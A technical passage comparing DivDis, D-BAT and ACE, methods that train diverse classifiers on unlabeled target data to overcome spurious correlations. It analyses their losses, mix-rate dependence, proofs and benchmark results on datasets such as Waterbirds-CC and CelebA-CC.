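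### Adding more heads

On the four-quadrant task, the boundaries of 20 linear heads spread across the whole range of straight lines that fit the source data, including the diagonal. Lee and colleagues conclude that DivDis can cover the near-optimal set if it has enough heads.

But the 20 heads cannot all be independent of one another. As shown above, two heads that fit the source labels are independent only if they disagree on every point in the two unlabeled quadrants. With only two classes, at least two of any three heads must make the same prediction on a given point. Additional heads can therefore reduce the average mutual information only by spreading out between the two extremes, which is consistent with the fan of boundaries.

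This kind of coverage is also much easier in the plane than with images. The lines through the center that fit the source data differ only in their angle, so 20 of them leave few gaps. For images, the near-optimal set has far more dimensions.

Benoit and colleagues found no benefit from extra heads on Waterbirds-CC. Using a network pretrained without labels, they measured worst-group accuracies of 49.4%, 51.7%, 49.6% and 48.4% for the best head out of two, three, four and five. These differences are well within the variation between runs. When they used up to 64 heads with a network pretrained on labeled photographs, accuracy fell. Their preliminary explanation is that the loss averages over all pairs of heads, and training no longer reduces it properly beyond about eight heads. They suggest that penalizing the most similar pair might work better. More heads can still help when more than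 two features predict the label, as Lee and colleagues found with collages of four pictures.

### Results under complete correlation

For the benchmarks, Lee and colleagues trained two heads, used the original validation sets as unlabeled target data, and chose the better head using 16 target labels. The table compares worst-group accuracy with and without the proportion term. The second column shows the worst-group accuracy of ERM or Group DRO, whichever was higher.

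| Task | Better of ERM and Group DRO | DivDis without proportion term | DivDis | DivDis, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 47.1% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 87.6% |
| CelebA-CC, mouth and lipstick | 59.3% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 90.8% |
| CelebA-CC, attractiveness and smiling | 61.3% | 69.3% | 68.5% | 79.5% |
| CelebA-CC, wavy hair and cheekbones | 83.7% | 62.0% | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| CelebA-CC, makeup and big lips | 23.0% | 67.4% | 73.5% | 84.8% |
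| MultiNLI-CC | 39.8% | 67.6% | 71.5% | 79.9% |

The table leaves out JTT because its row in the longer CelebA comparison seems to be shifted by one column. Its figures there for the smiling task are the same as its figures for the lipstick task in the main results. This suggests that JTT's doubtful result on Waterbirds-CC is correct and that the mistake is in the CelebA table. On MultiNLI-CC, where the figures look correct, JTT matches DivDis on average accuracy (80.0%) but has far lower worst-group accuracy.

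Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary two-member ensembles on Waterbirds-CC to test whether a second hypothesis and a few labels would be enough without the diversity loss. These ensembles reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, and choosing the better member with target labels raised it only to 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. Neither member had learned to recognize the birds well enough for the choice to matter. The 34.8% is surprisingly high compared with 7.0% for a single ERM network, since two networks trained in the same way should share its preference for the background.

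The proportion term matters less than the mutual-information term. Without the proportion term, DivDis still beats ERM and Group DRO by a wide margin on four of the six tasks. Adding it raises worst-group accuracy by four to six points on four tasks and lowers it by less than one point on the other two. On Waterbirds-CC, the 4.9-point gain is hard to distinguish from noise because the results without the term varied by 4.7 points.

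On Waterbirds-CC, the proportion term may also indicate which feature is right. About 77% of the source images are landbirds. According to Daniels and colleagues, 79% of the target images show landbirds but only 50% show land. If the prior is set to the source proportions, a head that follows the bird matches it almost exactly, unlike one that follows the background. The term would be misleading if the class proportions changed but the background proportions did not.

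DivDis does worse than even ERM on the wavy-hair task. ERM's result suggests that the network already relies more on hair than on cheekbones, which leaves little simplicity bias to correct. That alone does not explain why DivDis does worse, since one head could have learned the same rule as ERM. One possible reason is that wavy hair and high cheekbones tend to occur together in the target photographs. Making the heads independent would then push at least one of them away from the attribute it should predict.

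Benoit and colleagues later ran the published DivDis code on Waterbirds-CC and measured 70.5% worst-group accuracy for the better head, 12 points below the original figure. They turned off the random image alterations that DivDis applies in training and used a standard copy of Waterbirds, whereas Lee and colleagues had rebuilt the dataset. Their network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's labeled photographs. When a ResNet-50 started from random weights, DivDis reached only 25.0%, so its success on photographs depends heavily on features learned in pretraining.

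## D-BAT: training each new model to disagree with earlier ones

D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training) also uses unlabeled target data, but it trains separate networks one after another. The first is an ordinary ERM model. The second must fit the same source labels but make different predictions from the first on the unlabeled images. Pagliardini and colleagues released the method in 2022 and published it in 2023, at the same conference as DivDis.

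The D-BAT paper illustrates the idea with a model that recognizes a crowned crane by a simple feature that also appears in a picture of a porcupine, so the model calls the porcupine a crane. A second model that has to answer differently on the porcupine must use another feature, such as the crane's beak or red throat pouch.

### The worst-case target loss

D-BAT comes from an attempt to bound a model's loss on target data without target labels. Let L_T(f, g) be the expected loss on target data between the predictions of rules f and g. If the loss counts errors, this is the share of target images on which f and g differ. Let h_T be the true labeling of the target data, and let H_S be the set of rules with the lowest loss on the source data. ERM finds one member of H_S, which we call h₁. The loss we want to bound is L_T(h₁, h_T).

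Pagliardini and colleagues assume that at least one rule, h*, is optimal on both the source and the target. They also treat h* as interchangeable with the true target labeling, which is exact if h* makes no errors there. Since h* belongs to H_S, it follows that

L_T(h₁, h_T) = L_T(h₁, h*) ≤ max over h in H_S of L_T(h₁, h).

The right-hand side contains no target labels. To compute it, we look for a rule that best fits the source data and otherwise disagrees with h₁ as much as possible. D-BAT's second model approximates that rule.

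On Waterbirds-CC, the bound can be exact. Suppose that h₁ is the background rule and that the four combinations of bird and background are equally common in the target data. Among the four rules that fit the source labels, the "both" and "either" rules each differ from h₁ on a quarter of the target images, and the bird rule differs on half. The bird rule therefore gives the maximum disagreement, one half, which is exactly the error rate of the background rule.

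The shared-optimum assumption holds in this example because the bird rule is right everywhere. It can fail if some source labels are wrong. If a landbird on water is mislabeled "waterbird", the background rule fits that image and the bird rule does not, so the bird rule is no longer in H_S. The assumption also fails if the label's meaning changes between source and target, although we could not expect any method to transfer in that case.

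The bound is related to discrepancy, a quantity from domain adaptation theory, which studies how models trained on one distribution perform on another. The standard versions of discrepancy take the maximum over all rules in the model class. In the Waterbirds example, that maximum would be 1, because the reversed background rule differs from h₁ on every target image. Restricting the maximum to H_S excludes the reversed rule, which gets every source label wrong. The restricted bound is tighter, but valid only if H_S contains a rule that is right on the target.

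Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, place D-BAT in a family of methods that train a model h to maximize

α P_T[h(x) ≠ h₁(x)] − P_S[h(x) ≠ y],

where P_T and P_S are probabilities on target and source data and α sets the importance of disagreement. Other methods in the family use similar quantities to bound a model's error on unlabeled data, or to detect when incoming data have changed in a harmful way.

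D-BAT has a similar second use, because disagreement between its models can be a sign that neither prediction is reliable. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and used the other five as unlabeled data. They then tested the ensembles on photographs from another collection, CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave their predicted class a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. Accuracy on the original task was 91.2% for D-BAT and 92% for the ordinary ensembles.

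### The agreement loss

Training needs a loss with a usable gradient, so Pagliardini and colleagues minimize a measure of agreement instead of maximizing a count of disagreements. With two classes, the agreement loss on an unlabeled image x is

A(x) = −ln [ p₁(0 | x) p₂(1 | x) + p₁(1 | x) p₂(0 | x) ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two models. The expression in brackets is the chance that the two labels would differ if we drew one from each model independently.

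If the first model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.99, the loss is 3.92 when the second model does the same, 0.69 when it gives each class 0.5, and 0.02 when it gives "landbird" 0.99. If the first model gives each class 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whatever the second model predicts, so such images do not affect training.

D-BAT's agreement loss is a sum over individual images, so it works with small batches, whereas DivDis needs averages over many images. Pagliardini and colleagues also argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, but whether it is depends on the mix rate. The agreement loss also specifies which answer the second model should give on each image. If the first model uses the background, the second must contradict the background on every minority image to bring the loss to zero, so dividing those images by brightness, which can satisfy DivDis, isn't enough.

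With more than two classes, the method first groups them into two bins. One version puts the first model's predicted class in one bin and the other classes in the second. The published algorithm for larger ensembles uses the new model's predicted class instead, so that it builds the bins only once per image. Pagliardini and colleagues report that both versions worked well.

However, the two versions are not equivalent. Suppose the first model gives class A a probability of 1, and the second gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. With bins based on the first model's class, the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, because the second model gives 90% of its probability to other classes. With bins based on the second model's class, B, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The second version therefore also encourages the second model to concentrate its probability on one alternative.

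This difference matters for a theoretical question from Marchant and colleagues, who ask whether a model that minimizes such a loss also maximizes actual disagreement, given unlimited data and no restriction on the model. They prove that two related losses can fail this test when there are three or more classes, and they write that D-BAT's loss has no such guarantee either. They also prove that their own replacement, −ln(1 − p₂(k)), where k is the first model's label, passes. But D-BAT's loss reduces to the same expression if the first model is certain and the bins follow its predicted class. Their proof therefore covers that version of D-BAT, including the two-class case, but not the version with bins based on the new model's class.

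### Training in sequence

The complete procedure for two classes has two stages. First, train h₁ by ERM on the source data and freeze it. Then start h₂ from random weights and minimize

(1/N) [ Σ ℓ(h₂(xᵢ), yᵢ) + α Σ A(x̃ⱼ) ],

where the first sum runs over the N labeled source images and the second over the unlabeled images x̃ⱼ. The constraint that h₂ must belong to H_S has become an ordinary loss term, and the weight α decides how strictly it applies. Read literally, the formula gives disagreement twice as much influence if someone doubles the number of unlabeled images. The published algorithm avoids this by drawing one source image and one unlabeled image at each step.

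The derivation applies equally to both models, so they could also be trained together. Pagliardini and colleagues tried this with some success, but found the training unstable and advise against it, mainly because joint training can lose the ERM solution. In a two-dimensional example, a vertical line and a more complicated boundary both separated the classes. Sequential training found both, while joint training found two different boundaries that were each more complicated than the vertical line. We don't know in advance which feature is spurious, so the simplest rule is worth keeping in case it is the right one. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) nevertheless describes the method as training its models in parallel.

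Because the first model, h₁, is frozen, the second also depends on what h₁ learned. If h₁ uses both the bird and the background, disagreeing with it is no longer equivalent to classifying by the bird.

For a larger ensemble, D-BAT trains each new model to disagree with all the earlier ones by averaging its agreement losses with them. (The printed algorithm divides by one less than the number of earlier models, which is presumably a misprint, since it would mean dividing by zero for the second model.) With two classes, a third model can learn little from this loss. If the first two models predict opposite classes with certainty for an image, and the third gives one class the probability p, the third model's average loss is −½ [ln p + ln(1 − p)]. This is lowest at p = ½, so training pushes the third model toward giving both classes equal probability.

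This fits what Benoit and colleagues measured on Waterbirds-CC with a network pretrained on ImageNet. The best D-BAT model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether they trained two, three, four or five models. Each additional model is a complete network with its own training run. They tested DivDis with as many as 64 hypotheses but considered that many too computationally demanding for D-BAT.

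### A theorem with two binary features

Pagliardini and colleagues prove, in a very small setting, that disagreement leads to learning a new feature. Each input consists of two binary features, which we can think of as a color c and a shape s. In the source data, c, s and the label y are all 0 in half of the examples and all 1 in the other half. The first model has learned to predict c and ignores s. The unlabeled data contain only the two combinations in which c and s differ.

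| Color c | Shape s | Where it occurs | First model's label | Second model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | source | 0 | 0, to fit the source label |
| 1 | 1 | source | 1 | 1, to fit the source label |
| 0 | 1 | unlabeled data | 0 | 1, to disagree |
| 1 | 0 | unlabeled data | 1 | 0, to disagree |

On the unlabeled data, the average agreement loss is

−½ ln p₂(1 | c = 0, s = 1) − ½ ln p₂(0 | c = 1, s = 0).

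It reaches zero only if both probabilities are 1. This condition and the two source labels determine all four rows, and the last column matches the column for s. The second model therefore predicts the shape regardless of color.

The proof still holds if the first model is uncertain. If that model gave its preferred class a probability of only 0.9, complete disagreement would still minimize the loss, but the minimum would no longer be zero. However, the proof requires unlabeled data with none of the combinations of c and s found in the source. The theorem is worded more loosely, describing the unlabeled distribution as uniform over all triples (c, s, y) that do not occur in the source, which include triples such as c = 0, s = 0, y = 1. Under that reading, a third of the unlabeled inputs would look exactly like source inputs, and the second model would have to fit the source label on them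 while also contradicting the first model, which gives the same label. The proof in the appendix uses only the two combinations in which c and s conflict.

A mix rate of 1 is a strong assumption. For Waterbirds-CC, it would require a collection of unlabeled photographs containing only waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. If the first model follows the background, it is wrong on every photograph in the collection, so the opposite answer is always right. The agreement loss is then the same as the cross-entropy loss with the correct labels, so choosing the photographs this way provides the same information as labeling them.

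Pagliardini and colleagues expect the result to extend to any unlabeled data in which the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Ordinary target data could meet this weaker condition, but the theorem does not establish that the result would still hold. When source-like images are present, the strict requirement that h₂ belong to H_S would prevent it from contradicting their labels, whereas the weighted sum used in training only penalizes such contradictions.

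### Results with unlabeled target data

The main tests under complete correlation use Colored MNIST and the two paired-image sets. Pagliardini and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks on each dataset and averaged the results over five runs. The unlabeled data came from the test distribution, where the color in Colored MNIST and the digit in the paired images are random. The last column follows from that design, assuming that the ten colors are equally common.

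| Dataset | Random guessing | ERM | D-BAT, better model | Unlabeled images on which the features conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10% | 12.3% | 90.2% | about 90% |
| MNIST with Fashion-MNIST | 50% | 52.9% | 94.8% | about 50% |
| MNIST with CIFAR | 50% | 50.0% | 73.3% | about 50% |

These are large gains from the same source labels. The theorem does not guarantee them, because half of the unlabeled images in the paired sets show the same combinations as the source data. Colored MNIST comes closer to the theorem's condition because a random color matches the digit only one time in ten.

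D-BAT's weakest result is the 73.3% on MNIST with CIFAR, probably in part because photographs of cars and trucks are harder to tell apart than coats and dresses, and a small network has to learn the difference from scratch. DivDis exceeded 75% on a version of the same task, so neither method clearly outperforms the other here.

All three figures are for the better of the two models, which the researchers chose by accuracy on labeled validation images with a random color or digit. So one of the models had learned the core feature well, but the researchers needed labels from outside the source distribution to identify it.

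Pagliardini and colleagues also tried two older approaches on a similar dataset, in which zeros and ones accompany sevens and nines. Modular risk minimization searches a trained network for a smaller network that is free of the bias. It did no better than guessing, because a network that relies entirely on the simple digit may not contain one. Asymmetric tri-training, a domain adaptation method from 2017, encourages two classifiers to have different weights, which does not guarantee different predictions. The researchers tried four settings, and none produced a model that worked on the target data.

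### Choosing the disagreement weight

The best value of α ranged from 1 down to 10⁻⁶. It was 10⁻⁴ on the standard Waterbirds dataset and 10⁻⁵ on Office-Home, which contains pictures of 65 kinds of objects in four styles. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals for detecting cancer, it was 10⁻⁶. That was the smallest value in the search, so a smaller one might have done better.

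Pagliardini and colleagues give two explanations. One is overlap between the unlabeled and source data. If the first model is right on many unlabeled images, a second model that contradicts it there has to be wrong. An analysis by Marchant and colleagues makes this precise. Consider a kind of image that makes up a share p_S of the source data and p_T of the unlabeled data, and suppose that the first model gives it the correct label with certainty. Let q be the probability that the second model gives to the same label. Its loss on such images is

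−p_S ln q − α p_T ln(1 − q),

which is smallest at

q = 1 / (1 + α p_T / p_S).

If the image never occurs in the source data, q is zero for any positive α, and the second model should disagree completely. If the image is equally common in both datasets, q is 0.5 at α = 1 and 0.9999 at α = 10⁻⁴. A small α therefore preserves correct predictions on shared images and, in principle, still allows full disagreement on images absent from the source data.

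In the paired-image sets, each source combination makes up half of the source data and a quarter of the balanced target data. By the formula, the second model should start to misclassify source images when the weight α exceeds 2. Yet Benoit and colleagues used a weight of 5 in their main experiments on these sets, and on MNIST with CIFAR they found that larger weights generally gave better test accuracy. The formula assumes that the model can set its answer for each kind of image separately and is trained until it reaches the optimum. A real network may need a larger weight to stop relying on the simple feature during the available training time, so the formula explains why overlap favors small weights but can't be used to choose the weight.

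The other explanation is the size of the network. A large network may find an incidental difference between the two datasets, such as the way a hospital stains its tissue samples. It can then copy the first model's predictions on source images and reverse them on unlabeled ones, which satisfies both parts of the loss without learning a new feature for the actual task. Pagliardini and colleagues say D-BAT's main limitation is that it fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a different feature. They observed that larger networks needed a smaller weight on the disagreement term than the small networks used for the digit datasets. A smaller weight reduces the incentive both to take this shortcut and to look for another feature, and it is impossible to tell from the source labels whether a network has learned the shortcut or a new feature.

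## How often the features must disagree in the unlabeled data

DivDis and D-BAT both need unlabeled images on which the core feature and the spurious attribute imply different labels, but they work best with different proportions of these images. If waterbirds on land and landbirds on water make up half of a balanced photo collection, the bird and the background are independent, which suits DivDis. If they make up the whole collection, the bird and the background always imply different labels, which suits D-BAT. Without labels, a user usually doesn't know which case their collection is closer to.

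### Mix rate and spurious ratio

The mix rate r is one minus the spurious ratio when there are two features, but this conversion fails when there are more. Daniels and colleagues define the mix rate as the share of target examples on which at least two features disagree, whereas the spurious ratio is the share on which a single spurious feature agrees with the core feature. Suppose there are three independent features, each with two equally common values. Each spurious feature agrees with the core feature half the time, so its spurious ratio is 0.5. But all three features agree on only a quarter of the examples, so the mix rate is 0.75.

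### The penalty on the correct pair

Suppose one head follows the bird with certainty and the other follows the background. Suppose also that each head predicts each class for half of the target images. The heads then give the answers (0, 0) and (1, 1) on a share (1 − r)/2 of the images each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) on a share r/2 each. If they were independent, all four shares would be 1/4. The mutual information that DivDis penalizes is therefore

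(1 − r) ln [2(1 − r)] + r ln (2r) = ln 2 − H(r),

where H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r) is the binary entropy of the mix rate. H(r) is largest at r = 0.5, where it equals ln 2 and the penalty disappears.

When the bird and the background imply the same label, the two models in the correct pair agree, and D-BAT's agreement loss is infinite if both are certain. The last column of the table therefore assumes that each model assigns a probability of 0.99 to its predicted label. The loss is then 3.92 on each image where the models agree and 0.02 on each image where they disagree.

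| Mix rate | Spurious ratio | DivDis penalty on the correct pair | D-BAT penalty on the correct pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 3.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 2.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

The DivDis column is symmetric, but high and low mix rates have different consequences. Above 0.5, the correct heads disagree too often to be independent. They can reduce the penalty by agreeing on some of the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the source labels don't penalize this because the source data contain no such images. Below 0.5, the correct heads agree too often, even though they already disagree on all of these images. To reduce the penalty, a head would have to misclassify images that look like source images, which would raise its cross-entropy loss.

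How well the cross-entropy loss prevents such mistakes depends on the weight of the mutual-information term. If a network can choose its prediction for each kind of image independently, a head starts to get source labels wrong when that weight exceeds 1 / [(1 − r) ln((1 − r)/r)], where r is the mix rate. This threshold is about 0.5 at r = 0.1 and about 1.2 at r = 0.25, and it grows without limit as r approaches 0.5.

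### When the correct pair has the lowest loss

Daniels and colleagues (who published their analysis in 2025) ask at which mix rates the correct pair reaches the lowest possible value of each method's target loss. They call a loss "proper" if it does. For DivDis, the lowest value is zero, which requires the two features to be independent. They prove that this happens exactly when the mix rate equals

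r* = P(c = 0) P(s = 1) + P(c = 1) P(s = 0),

where c is the label implied by the core feature and s the label implied by the spurious attribute. This is the rate at which the features would disagree if they were independent. For D-BAT, the lowest value is also zero, but it requires disagreement on every target image, so the loss is proper only at a mix rate of 1.

Minimizing a proper loss may still not lead to the correct pair, because other pairs can have an equally low loss. Daniels and colleagues give the example of ERM, which has no target loss, so every pair ties for the lowest value and the loss is trivially proper. DivDis at independence has a less extreme form of the same weakness, because heads that divide the minority images by brightness can also be independent, as shown earlier. To rule out such ties, the correct pair would need a strictly lower loss than any other.

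Both results also leave out the source labels. If D-BAT's second model had to fit the source labels exactly and could use only the bird and the background, the bird rule would be its best choice at any mix rate above zero, because that rule disagrees with the background rule on every image where the source labels allow disagreement. Similarly, in the balanced case the correct pair would remain the best choice for DivDis at any mix rate up to 0.5. The mix rate therefore does more harm when training puts a large weight on diversity.

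The features can be independent at a mix rate other than 0.5. In the version of CelebA-CC that Daniels and colleagues use, the label is hair color and the spurious attribute is gender. About one in fifty of the conflicting photographs shows a blond man, and the rest show dark-haired women. When the researchers change the mix rate while keeping these proportions, they also change how common each hair color and gender is, which shifts r*. The table gives their values for this dataset and for a two-class version of MultiNLI-CC.

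| Actual mix rate | r* on CelebA-CC | r* on two-class MultiNLI-CC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

DivDis is proper where the first column equals r*, at 0.75 on CelebA-CC and 0.5 on MultiNLI-CC. On Waterbirds-CC, it is proper at 0.5, the validation set's mix rate.

Imbalance also makes the penalty smaller. From the shares that Daniels and colleagues report for CelebA-CC, we calculate that the mutual information between hair color and gender is about 0.04 at a mix rate of 0.5 and 0.10 at a mix rate of 1, compared with 0.69 at a mix rate of 1 in the balanced case. We therefore expect a high mix rate to harm DivDis less on these photographs than on balanced data.

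### A proposition about the four-quadrant task

Benoit and colleagues had already studied the same question in a paper they released in 2023 and presented at a conference in 2024. Their Proposition 1 concerns the four-quadrant task and assumes that all boundaries are straight lines through the center and that the first model has learned the spurious rule. To separate the effect of the loss from that of training order, they also introduce DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains its hypotheses one after another, as D-BAT does.

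| Mix rate of the unlabeled data | Second model from D-BAT | Second model from DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the true rule | the diagonal rule |
| 0.5 | the spurious rule with its labels reversed | the true rule |

The values in the DivDis-Seq column can be derived by counting. To be independent of the first model here, the second model must agree with it on half of the unlabeled points. The two already agree on the share 1 − r that looks like the source data. When r is above 0.5, they must also agree on a further share r − 1/2, where the second model is wrong because the spurious rule is wrong. On the full square, where half of the points are conflicting, the second model's accuracy is 1/2 + 1/(4r), which is 75% at a mix rate of 1, 83% at 0.75 and 100% at 0.5.

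The D-BAT result for a mix rate of 0.5 is less well supported. The reversed spurious rule disagrees with the first model everywhere, but it also gets every training label wrong. Benoit and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that D-BAT still chooses the rule, regardless of the source loss or the disagreement weight α. Their proof assumes that both models are certain of every prediction. Any other rule agrees with the first model on some unlabeled points, and under this assumption its agreement loss is infinite.

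But a model that is certain and wrong also has an infinite cross-entropy loss. If cross-entropy is the training loss, as is usual, the reversed rule has infinite loss on the source data and the true rule has infinite loss on the unlabeled data, so the proof does not establish which is better. The proof would work with a bounded source loss, such as the error rate.

We can compare the two rules properly by letting the second model give its chosen class a probability slightly below 1. Let a be its loss when it gives the desired answer and b the larger loss when it gives the opposite answer. If the first model is certain, the totals are

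true rule: a + α[(1 − r)b + ra]

reversed rule: b + αa.

The reversed rule has the lower total only if α > 1/(1 − r), so at a mix rate of 0.5 the weight must be above 2. Benoit and colleagues add a similar condition, that for less certain models the result holds if α is large enough. The balanced half of the proposition therefore applies to D-BAT with a large disagreement weight.

Pagliardini and colleagues' results on the paired-image sets support this reading. They used weights of at most 1, and at a mix rate of about 0.5 the better D-BAT model scored well above 50%, which is what a reversed digit rule would have scored.

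The proposition also states that both boundaries rotate gradually as the mix rate falls from 1 to 0.5, but the proof for D-BAT gives a sudden jump to the reversed rule as soon as the unlabeled data fill any part of the source quadrants. Benoit and colleagues attribute the gradual rotation in their experiments to the finite number of unlabeled points. Less certain predictions and a finite weight could also explain it.

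The researchers repeated the experiment with a small neural network that could learn curved boundaries. D-BAT found the true rule only at a mix rate of 1, and at 0.75 and 0.5 it misclassified some of the training data. DivDis-Seq fitted the training data at all three rates but found the true rule only at 0.5. The original DivDis, whose heads train together, also failed to find the true rule at a mix rate of 1, although the researchers offer no proof for that version.

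### Is mutual information the wrong measure?

These results settle a dispute between the two founding papers. Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure" of diversity because it would lead DivDis to treat two models with exactly opposite predictions as having no diversity. Lee and colleagues wanted DivDis to behave this way.

To test their claim, Pagliardini and colleagues fixed one classifier with a horizontal boundary and rotated a second classifier's boundary from horizontal to vertical. Every position fitted the training data. They measured the classifiers' disagreement and mutual information on the unlabeled points, using Lee and colleagues' code to compute mutual information. Disagreement was highest when the second boundary was vertical, which is correct, but mutual information was lowest when it was diagonal.

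However, they drew the unlabeled points only from the two quadrants in which the features conflict, so the mix rate was 1. In the final version of Lee and colleagues' paper, the target data fill all four quadrants and the mix rate is 0.5. The next table gives both measures, relative to the spurious rule, for both kinds of data.

| Unlabeled data | Second rule | Share of points with different predictions | Mutual information |
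|---|---|---|---|
| Two conflicting quadrants | True rule | 1 | 0.69 |
| Two conflicting quadrants | Diagonal rule | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two conflicting quadrants | Reversed spurious rule | 1 | 0.69 |
| All four quadrants | True rule | 1/2 | 0 |
| All four quadrants | Diagonal rule | 1/4 | 0.13 |
| All four quadrants | Reversed spurious rule | 1 | 0.69 |

Minimizing mutual information selects the diagonal rule when the unlabeled data contain only the two conflicting quadrants, as Pagliardini and colleagues found, but it selects the true rule when the data contain all four. The criticism therefore holds for the unlabeled data they used, but not for the data in Lee and colleagues' paper.

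Maximizing disagreement has a different weakness because it cannot by itself rule out the reversed spurious rule. On the conflicting quadrants, the reversed rule and the true rule make the same predictions, and only the source labels distinguish them. On all four quadrants, the reversed rule disagrees most with the spurious rule. If we exclude the reversed rule because it contradicts the source labels, the true rule ranks first for both kinds of data. Maximizing disagreement is therefore the more robust principle as long as the second model fits the source labels, which D-BAT's weighted loss encourages but does not guarantee.

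### Changing the mix rate of image data

Benoit and colleagues then varied the mix rate of the unlabeled data in the MNIST-CIFAR task, changing only how often a zero accompanied a car in those images. They kept the training data completely correlated and used the same kind of small convolutional network for all methods. They measured the accuracy of the best hypothesis on separate test images in which digit and vehicle were unrelated.

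D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1, while DivDis and DivDis-Seq did best at 0.5. A method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other mix rates. As the mix rate approached zero, every method's accuracy approached chance, because the digit and the vehicle agreed in nearly all the unlabeled images. The pattern was the same for the clothing pairs, and training more hypotheses did not make up for an unfavorable mix rate.

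Benoit and colleagues deliberately used large diversity weights in these experiments, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for both versions of DivDis. By the formula above, a weight of 5 could make D-BAT prefer the reversed rule at any mix rate below 0.8, which may contribute to its decline. The large weights probably aren't the only cause, because D-BAT still did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5 when the researchers chose the best weight for each mix rate using labeled validation images. Another likely reason is that a lower mix rate leaves D-BAT with fewer images on which disagreeing with the first model leads to the right answer.

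The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, a dataset of face photographs in which hair color is the label and gender is the spurious attribute. Benoit and colleagues report average test accuracy on it at three mix rates.

| Mix rate of the unlabeled data | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again has its highest accuracy at the predicted rate, but loses less than two points at the other method's best rate. D-BAT has no advantage over DivDis-Seq even at a mix rate of 1. Whether the data contain any conflicting images matters much more here, since both methods lose at least eight points when the mix rate falls from 0.5 to 0. The smaller penalty on unbalanced data may help explain why DivDis-Seq does so well at a mix rate of 1. Accuracy can also change more in a small group, such as blond men, than the average shows.

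Benoit and colleagues suggest either collecting unlabeled data with the mix rate that a method needs or combining the two losses according to an estimate of the mix rate. Both remedies require information about how often the features conflict, which the source labels do not contain.

### Five mix rates on six datasets

Daniels and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing DivDis, D-BAT, ERM and their own method, ACE, at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. ACE encourages disagreement only on the target examples where its heads already disagree most. The user sets a minimum mix rate in advance, and the researchers tried 0.1 and 0.5.

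The experiments used the clothing and vehicle pairs, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC, the two-class MultiNLI-CC, and a version of the four-quadrant task with tightly clustered points. Each method trained two hypotheses, with three runs per setting. The researchers used test labels to match each hypothesis to a feature, and the main score is the method's gain over ERM in accuracy averaged over the two features. On Waterbirds-CC, for example, a method does well only if it learns both the bird and the background.

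| Method | Results across the mix rates, averaged over the six datasets |
|---|---|
| DivDis | best at 0.5, worse on either side |
| D-BAT | best at 1, worse at lower rates, with a low median throughout |
| ACE with a minimum of 0.1 | ahead of all other methods at 0.1, but its own accuracy falls as the rate rises |
| ACE with a minimum of 0.5 | ahead of all other methods at 0.5 and above, poor at lower rates |

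DivDis and D-BAT reach their highest scores at the mix rates the propositions predict. However, ACE with an assumed minimum mix rate of 0.5 beats DivDis at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, so a proper loss did not make either method the best available. ACE also depends on the mix rate, but it can tolerate rates above its assumed minimum.

Daniels and colleagues suspect that D-BAT's low median comes from datasets on which neither feature is much simpler than the other. The first model may then learn a mixture of the two, and a second model that disagrees with it does not isolate the core feature. If so, a better mix rate would not solve the problem, because it lies in the first model.

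The results for individual datasets mostly follow the same pattern, with two differences. First, DivDis was more accurate on the core feature than on the spurious one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, even though the source labels fit both equally well and ERM relies more on the spurious one. The combined score therefore understates how well DivDis works for someone who needs only the core feature. Second, ACE with a minimum of 0.5 did about as well as or better than every other method on worst-group accuracy across the mix rates on Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC. Its average was poor at low mix rates, but its worst-group accuracy on these more realistic datasets was not.

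How the researchers tuned the methods may have affected the size of the gaps. They tuned each method's diversity weight at the datasets' default mix rates, usually close to 0.5, and kept it fixed at the other rates because the best values had varied little in early experiments. They chose the weights without target labels, using the combined loss on held-out source and target data. That loss predicted test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE, but for DivDis and D-BAT it was reliable only when the mix rate suited the method. DivDis and D-BAT therefore have a second disadvantage at an unsuitable mix rate, because a user without target labels may choose the wrong settings.

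## ACE: disagreement on selected examples only

DivDis and D-BAT apply their diversity losses to every unlabeled image, including those on which the core feature and the spurious attribute imply the same label. Each loss therefore suits only certain mix rates. ACE, which Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025, trains its two heads to disagree only on the images where they already come closest to disagreeing. The user needs only a likely lower bound on the mix rate. Someone who expects at least one photograph in five to show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water can set this bound to 0.2, and the loss then doesn't apply to the remaining photographs.

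### The loss and the alternating update

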